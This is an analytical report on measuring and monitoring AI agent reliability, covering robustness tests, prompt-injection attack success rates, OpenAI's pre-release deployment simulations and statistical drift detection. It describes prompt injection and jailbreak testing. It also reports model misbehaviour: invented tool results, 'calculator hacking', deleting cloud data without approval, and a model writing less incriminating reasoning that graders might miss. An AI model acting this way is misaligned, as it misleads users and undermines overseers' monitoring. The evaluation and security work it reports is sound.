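Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, with average robustness ratios of 0.97 and 0.95 across the 15 agents. Rewordings caused the most trouble, with an average ratio of 0.86. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical failures better than rewordings, but the retries built into the fault test may explain part of the difference. Rewordings did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, while a research agent in GAIA that misreads a question can start an entirely different search.

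Predictability matters most to a shop that wants the agent to hand over cases it is likely to get wrong. Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench most agents' confidence was no better than chance for telling which results to trust. An agent that is right on 80% of tasks and states 80% confidence on every one is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which cases to review.

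The newest models broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents on the dashboard score 0.50 or lower for mildness, which means that their average violation carried at least the weight of a medium one. The scoring is also lenient, because the study gives exposed personal data a medium weight even though GPT-4o's instructions class it as high severity. The refund shop would need its own scale because it treats leaked bank details as a severe failure.

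The study has other limitations. It used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another scaffold could give different results. It used a language model to judge safety, and its choice of metrics was partly subjective. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are in use. The format tests don't include larger changes, such as a migrated database or a new version of a tool, and the study doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

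A robustness test needs to be checked as carefully as the agent, because the test software can also have faults. Before the final version, agents working on GAIA tasks could find the correct answers in a file on their own system or on websites that had copied the benchmark, and every task with a modern Excel file failed because a software component was missing. Rabanser and colleagues fixed these problems.

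Results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

On 25 November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, and its newest model dated from May. It therefore omitted models such as Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Newer models may be more consistent. GPT-6 Astra's outcome consistency was 0.97 in the repeated runs on 50 desktop tasks described in the first section. This is higher than any agent's on the dashboard, but it comes from a different benchmark.

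### Whether reliability follows from capability

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so reliability needs no separate measurement. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence is accurate for every answer it gives.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at perfect accuracy but consider it of little practical use, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, as A and B do.

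The dashboard partly supports both sides. The six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate. But the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on how the study measures reliability. The least accurate agent solves only 17% of tasks but has an overall reliability score of 0.69, because it fails consistently (0.80 for outcome consistency) and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. Since reliability scores start so high, they have less room to rise than accuracy does.

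The objection is strongest for consistency. An agent with average accuracy a can't have a true outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy sets no such limit on robustness, since an agent could solve every task as originally worded and fail when the tasks are rephrased. High accuracy is evidence of robustness only if the test already includes the changed conditions.

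### Attacks and the number of attempts

Rewordings and faults happen by accident, but an attacker deliberately searches for an input that makes the system misbehave. A common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Developers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

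This rate means little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Safeguards | Success in one attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
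| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | On | – | 57.1% |

The same model could thus be described as having an attack success rate of 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%.

The success rate over 200 attempts also can't be calculated from the 17.8% rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 79% of the time. The attackers needed 200 attempts to reach about the same rate, probably because some test scenarios were much harder to breach than others. Developers should therefore publish the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

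The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. The agency Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for attacks on coding agents from the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attackers adapted their methods as they went and had 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios breached within 200 attempts, the attackers failed in almost every scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

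An attacker's resources include time, money, automated tools, knowledge of the system and the ability to see why an attempt failed. The success rate of a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence of how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source. The bound doesn't cover a new method, because it comes from a different source.

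More recent models have done better on standard tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Both results compare models on a fixed test, so they are weaker evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker. The September card also reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5.1. The strength of that finding depends on how hard the testers tried to find one.

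*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that making models more robust isn't enough, and that the surrounding system should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the security rules. The refund shop could test both the model and the surrounding system. Suppose attackers persuade the agent to issue an improper refund in 5% of attempts, but the payment system blocks every payment above what the customer paid. As long as that block works, the success rate for stealing more than the price of an order is zero.

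### From test results to a field estimate

A robustness test deliberately contains more difficult cases than ordinary use does. To estimate the failure rate in use, the shop multiplies the failure rate in each condition by the share of tasks that occur in it, and adds up the results:

field failure rate = sum of (share of tasks × failure rate)

| Condition | Share of tasks | Failure rate | Contribution |
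|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Very informal wording | 7% | 0.3% | 0.021% |
| Changed data format | 2% | 1% | 0.020% |
| Tool fault | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |
| All | 100% | | 0.151% |

The shop should expect about 1,510 failures a month, not the 1,000 it would predict from normal conditions. The three difficult conditions cover 10% of tasks but account for 40% of failures. The conditions must not overlap, so if informal messages often arrive during tool faults, that combination needs its own row.

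Measuring the rates requires checking many tasks. To estimate the 0.3% rate for informal wording to within 20%, employees would have to check about 32,000 informally worded tasks. The number of failures also depends on each condition's share of tasks. If tool faults affected 2% of tasks instead of 1%, and the share of normal tasks fell by the same amount, the shop would see about 190 more failures a month.

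When a test injects faults far more often than they occur in real use, the shop needs to work out the loss on the affected tasks before it can estimate the overall loss in use. Suppose an agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 86% in a test where 19% of tasks meet an error. If the other tasks are unaffected, accuracy on those 19% must fall by about 21 points, to 69%. If only 1% of tasks meet an error in real use, overall accuracy falls by about 0.2 points, compared with 4 in the test.

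This calculation requires knowing the shares. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody knows them for a general-purpose agent, because it may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, and its users and surroundings keep changing. This is partly why they report separate scores for each dimension instead of a single probability of failure in use. The refund agent has a narrow job and a complete log, so the shop can estimate the shares for ordinary conditions.

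The method fails for attacks even with a perfect log, because the attacker chooses the condition. Suppose the agent accepts requests by chat, email and uploaded document, and attacks succeed 0.1% of the time through each of the first two and 5% of the time through the third. If 1,000 attacks were spread evenly across the three channels, about 17 would succeed. But attackers who discover the difference will send all 1,000 as documents, and about 50 will succeed. Last month's shares can't predict this change, because attackers move to whichever channel fails most often.

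If the shop fixes the weakness in documents, attackers may look for another in chat or email. The shop should therefore leave attacks out of the weighted average and report the success rate for each channel, with the number of attempts and the attackers' resources. For planning, it can multiply the weakest channel's rate by the number of attempts it expects, and use the payment system's daily cap to limit the loss if that number is too low.

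## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

A shop can predict a new version's failure rate by running it on a random sample of recent conversations. The sample already contains informal messages and odd date formats in their usual proportions, so the shop doesn't have to estimate how common each condition is. After release, it can measure the real rate in the same way and compare it with the forecast.

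OpenAI uses this method, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast how often new ChatGPT models will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest, including the old reply.
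2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Have a grader, in this case another language model, check the replies for each category. The share it flags is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

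Suppose the refund shop replays 200,000 conversations from March with a new version of its agent, and the grader flags 240 replies, so the forecast failure rate is 0.12%. If the grader flags 0.15% of real replies in April, after the release, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.25.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories the study tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

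The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they saw the real rates, so that they could not adjust the method, even unintentionally, to match the results. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

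The study compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used each category's rate from GPT-5.2 unchanged. The other converted scores on hard test prompts into expected rates. These prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three model changes, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

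The gap is partly due to how the study treated ties. In three of the 13 cases, all about extremism, neither the old nor the new model failed any of the hard prompts, and the study counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts were right in 9 and the simulation in 8.

Before release, a developer can see only the predicted changes, so they can't tell which rates will actually change by 1.5 times. In the published figures, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least that size, and 10 of them were in the right direction. That record is still useful for deciding which categories to investigate before a release.

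### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale. But some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the forecast that rates would not change.

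According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Simulation | No change | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
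| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The simulation also underestimated the rates of eight of the 11 types of disallowed content, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety forecast.

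For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies they found among N real ones:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and an error raises the score more if the behaviour is common. The simulation beat the forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its loss on fabricated facts offset its large gain on tool results, and a further loss on calculator hacking made its average worse than that of the no-change forecast.

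The simulation did beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting categories that changed favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

The simulation did better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the results. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones they made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

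### Separating changes in traffic from faults in the simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users behave differently after the release or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. These contain the messages users actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the simulated environment.

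forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

The first factor measures the change in traffic, and the second measures the fault in the environment. Suppose the refund shop replays its April conversations with the new version and gets a failure rate of 0.10%. The change in traffic made the forecast of 0.12% too high by a factor of 1.2, while the environment made it too low by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.25.

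For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it.

This result is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But it comes from one release involving two fairly similar models. A model with new abilities could attract new kinds of requests, and the study provides no evidence of how well the method would work on them.

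Sampling more recent conversations might reduce the error from traffic. The study sampled from a long window, more than seven weeks for GPT-5.2, and rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Part of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to a model's instructions while it was in use.

### Replaying agents without real consequences

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. If the refund shop connected an untested version to the live payment system, the test could pay out wrong refunds. The shop could instead test it with the order records saved in its log and a stand-in for the payment system.

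OpenAI has a second language model write the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from the company's employees. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them.

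A simulation that looks realistic can still give the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. But realism has to be checked again for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated version won only 42% of realism comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts in April but called the method experimental and its biases sometimes significant. By July the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. A team freezes a forecast in order to check it later, so if it improves its method, it also needs to keep the old one running until the check is complete. It should also save the simulated replies so that a new grader can mark both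 them and the real ones.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same conversations with the old and new models and forecast the difference in their failure rates. A simulation fault that affects both models equally does not change their relative rates. The simulation of coding work inside the company predicted that the new model would take severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than the old one. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

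OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Where OpenAI's graders rely on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour being harder to detect.

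### What the forecasts leave out

Rare failures may not appear in the sample. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed they would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with an expected count of 20 has only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the detection threshold is about 0.003% of replies (20 in 700,000). Even with ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

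A sample of 200,000, about the number of conversations the study had from GPT-5.2, would raise the threshold to 0.01%. The refund agent's limit for severe failures is 0.001%, so the search could miss a new kind of severe failure that occurs at ten times the limit. For known behaviours, OpenAI says the method works down to rates of about one in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures require other methods, such as extrapolating from the riskiest queries.

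The researchers have done little to test the assumption that the search finds anything that occurs ten times. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found afterwards that a simulation would have revealed it before release. But it was the most common misbehaviour they measured in that model, so it was probably easy to find.

The forecasts also cover only some of OpenAI's usage. The study left out business accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise), temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out the API too, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. If the refund agent ran on one of these models, it would use the API, so the shop would have to replay its own conversations instead of adopting OpenAI's rates.

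Each forecast covers a single reply, but in use, a reply affects what the user writes next. If a new version of the refund agent is curt, customers may become angry and send messages unlike any in the old log. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Finally, a forecast can match the later measurement even when both are wrong. Suppose 0.2% of the refund agent's replies are failures, both in the simulation and after release, and the grader misses half of them each time. Both measured rates are then 0.1%, so the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The shop still needs human checks to correct for the grader's errors.

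Models can often recognize conventional pre-release tests as tests, but this problem is much smaller with simulated conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, its answer was yes for 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Usually only the company that runs a chatbot has its logs. To see whether outsiders could use public data instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, versus 50%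 for guessing.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to show that a model meets a numerical limit.

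Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the other categories. These six include false claims about tools and about finished work. WildChat contains mostly short conversations, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, so it would be a poor substitute for the refund shop's own log.

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the two methods ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Both rankings may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the rare, serious failures that Petri targets. GPT-5.4 may also be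 biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Outsiders can't tell how far WildChat's rates are from the real ones without access to the private logs. Sheahan and Carroll therefore want AI companies to compare newer public datasets, including long conversations with tool use, with their own records.

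## Detecting change over time and across versions

A team usually checks a forecast once, soon after a release, but the failure rate can change at any time afterwards. Suppose the refund agent's measured failure rate rises from 0.10% in March to 0.18% in June. The rise could have four causes:

- **Different inputs:** customers place more orders in foreign currencies, on which the agent fails more often.
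- **A changed world:** the shop shortens its refund period, so the same message now has a different correct answer.
- **A new version:** someone has changed the model, the prompt or a tool.
- **A change in how failures are found:** the shop has switched to a grader that catches more of them.

If the shop has kept its log and its old grader, it can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

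| Agent | Tasks | Grader | Measured failure rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March version | March | March | 0.10% | |
| March version | March | June | 0.12% | × 1.2, from the grader |
| June version | March | June | 0.15% | × 1.25, from the version |
| June version | June | June | 0.18% | × 1.2, from inputs or the world |

To split the last factor, the shop can calculate June's failure rate for each type of order and weight these rates by March's mix of orders. If this brings the overall rate back to 0.15%, the mix explains the rise. If the overall rate stays at 0.18%, the agent now fails more often on the same types of order, and a change in the refund rules is a likely reason. The size of each factor can depend on the sequence of the steps, for example if the new version is worse only on foreign-currency orders.

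A change in how people find failures is easy to overlook. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes the monitoring of an AI system that draws outlines on scans for radiotherapy. Staff corrected the outlines less in routine use than in tests before the system was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. They might have come to trust the system too much, but according to the paper, it is more likely that they had taken extra care during the tests. Either would reduce corrections even if the outlines had not improved.

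A company that rents its model from another company may not know when it has been given a new version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) devised a cheap test for this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The test sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the test averages them over several requests in each of two periods and compares the averages. It then randomly shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the one observed.

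Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes, a little more than one per service per year. The test doesn't show whether a change made the answers worse, and it works only on services that reveal the probabilities, which 23% of those on one large marketplace did.

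Without such a test, a silent change is hard to distinguish from chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a hint of an unannounced change. But agents often get different results on the same task even when nothing has changed, so one failure is weak evidence.

### Why tests for input drift can mislead

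Many monitoring tools compare new inputs with old ones, because this doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate drift, and a change in the correct output for a given input concept drift. If a shop shortens its refund period, for example, customers may keep sending its AI agent the same messages. If the agent still applies the old rule, a test that compares only inputs won't detect the error.

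*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested drift detection on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before labels showed which were fraudulent. A combination of indicators that need no labels detected covariate drift every time, but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. No indicator of this kind could have detected it, because the inputs were the same with and without the drift. Fraudsters exploit this by making their transactions look like ordinary ones.

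Some tools instead estimate accuracy from the model's stated confidence. Solozobov points out that this works only while the confidence remains well calibrated. Concept drift tends to spoil the calibration, and the estimate is then usually too high.

Input tests can also raise an alarm when errors have not risen. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied two chest X-ray models that turn each image into 1,024 numbers, then multiply these by a fixed matrix to get scores for each disease. The researchers altered the 1,024 numbers only in directions that the matrix turns into zero, so the scores stayed the same. A drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six of these changes, while a test on the scores raised none. For ordinary changes such as blur and noise, the average shift in the models' output probabilities best predicted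 how much their error would grow.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a real hospital system. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived in Mississauga, Canada. A drift test detected the disease's arrival after some delay, while the model's overall accuracy score hardly changed.

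Kore and colleagues still recommend input tests to signal when to collect new labels and measure performance again. Average performance can also hide a decline on one disease, and automatic labels may themselves become less accurate as patients change. But input tests need a lot of data. With 4,000 images, the researchers could detect a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients, but with 500 they found no significant result for any size of change they tried. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 images.

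False alarms also depend on settings. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The Population Stability Index, a measure common in banking, sorts each input feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share in a reference period. At the customary threshold of 0.2, the index triggered an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. With ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18, so a few cases falling in different bins can push it over the threshold.

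One of the other detectors gave very few false alarms but also almost never detected real drift. Singh's detailed counts are identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run, so they don't support the paper's claim that the correction substantially reduced false alarms.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Measuring failures directly avoids most of these problems. Suppose the shop confirms an average of 33 failures a day among its 33,000 daily tasks. If failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of √33, or 5.7. A control chart plots each day's count and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 50 or below 16. Even if the failure rate hasn't changed, the count will exceed 50 about once every 15 months.

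The chart detects sudden jumps well, but it uses only one day's count at a time. If the average rises to 40 failures a day, only about one day in 19 will exceed 50, so the shop should expect to wait about 19 days for an alarm.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses instead. Each day the shop adds that day's failures to a running total and subtracts 36.4, a value between the old and new averages. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. If the alarm level is set so that false alarms are as rare as on the control chart, the CUSUM detects the rise to 40 in about a week.

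*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* compared CUSUM with a control chart of daily averages in a simulated clinic with 100 X-rays a day. Up to 1% of the images in the first month, and 2% to 4% in the second, were of a kind the model had not been trained to read. CUSUM detected the change on the first day of the second month, but the daily averages stayed within the control chart's limits.

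For rare failures, the test can update after every task. Let θ₀ be the acceptable failure rate and θ₁ the higher rate the shop wants to detect. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for outcomes that are either failures or successes:

new score = max(0, old score + W)

W = ln(θ₁/θ₀) after a failure, and ln[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] after a success

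Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in severe failures from 10 to 30 per million tasks. Each severe failure adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score, and each correct task subtracts 0.00002, so about 55,000 correct tasks cancel one severe failure.

The shop can also adjust the score for the mix of orders by giving each type its own θ₀. If foreign-currency orders normally fail severely 200 times per million, each correct one subtracts 20 times as much from the score as a correct average order. An increase in such orders then doesn't cause an alarm unless they also fail more often than usual.

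### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. If the shop ran one on each day's new tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it instead tested all the data so far each day, the chance would grow more slowly but would still approach 100% over time.

A sequential test solves this by tracking a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable all the results so far would be under two different failure rates. The ratio starts at 1. For the refund agent, each severe failure multiplies it by 3, and each correct task multiplies it by about 0.99998. When the ratio reaches 20, the shop concludes that the failure rate has risen.

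If the severe failure rate is still 10 per million, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who bets at fair odds. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds whether the shop checks the ratio once a year or after every task, which is why statisticians call the test anytime-valid.

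The logarithm of the ratio shows how long detection takes. It has to rise from 0 to ln 20, which is 3.0. At 30 failures per million, its average rise per task is:

0.00003 × ln 3 − 0.00002 ≈ 0.000013

Dividing 3.0 by this gives an average of about 231,000 checked tasks. The true figure is somewhat higher because the last failure usually carries the ratio past 20. If the shop could check every task, it would detect the rise in a week. At 10,000 audits a month, it would need almost two years, during which severe failures could continue unnoticed at three times the limit.

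A long period without problems makes this test slower. If the agent first handles a million tasks with the usual 10 severe failures, the logarithm falls to about −9. It then has to rise by 12 instead of 3, which takes about 927,000 tasks. A CUSUM with the same alarm level avoids this by never falling below zero, and needs about 190,000 tasks. But it lacks the lifetime guarantee and would raise a false alarm about once every 2.7 million tasks.

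One compromise is to run several sequential tests that start at different times and divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among them. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) recommends a version of this. In its experiments, an anytime-valid test took about 20% longer to detect a change than repeated ordinary tests. When a change was close to the alarm threshold, the ordinary tests reached a firm conclusion in 63% of runs, but those conclusions were split almost evenly between the two possible answers.

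### Monitoring with few or late labels

Most operators can check only a small share of outputs, and often only after a delay. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes separate tests for changes in the data and changes in performance. Only the performance tests need labels.

Oda combines two measurements in one monitor. The first compares old and new inputs. The second detects concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and should stay at zero if only the inputs change. On 40 artificial data streams of 20,000 cases, the monitor gave no false alarms and identified the type of every change. A detector that used only the inputs missed every concept drift. Detectors that tracked only the model's errors also gave alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would lead an operator to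 retrain the model for almost no benefit.

The streams were simple, so the perfect record may not hold for data such as customer messages. Oda's monitor is also slower than some rivals when a change is abrupt, and it can't work around missing labels. It detected concept drift after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. For the refund shop, a bank dispute that takes two months to arrive adds two months to the detection time.

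When true labels arrive promptly but are scarce, a grader can supplement them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with an anytime-valid test. At each step, the monitor receives one case with a true label and 15 that only a grader has marked. It uses the labelled cases to correct the grader's bias, then calculates a lower bound on the system's average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the error before deployment by more than a set tolerance.

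In one experiment, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor, which used a grader, raised an alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530. The grader thus shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%. More accurate graders led to earlier alarms, with the best at about step 450. In a test with images, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm within the period studied.

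These gains are useful but modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. Their monitor also tracks the average since the start, so a long period of good performance would delay an alarm, as it does with the likelihood ratio.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

It took Anthropic weeks to tell apart the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code.

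| Change | In effect | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless users chose another setting |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls the changes overlapping, although only the first two were in effect together, from 26 March to 7 April. The changes affected different users, so the complaints described different symptoms, and the overall effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

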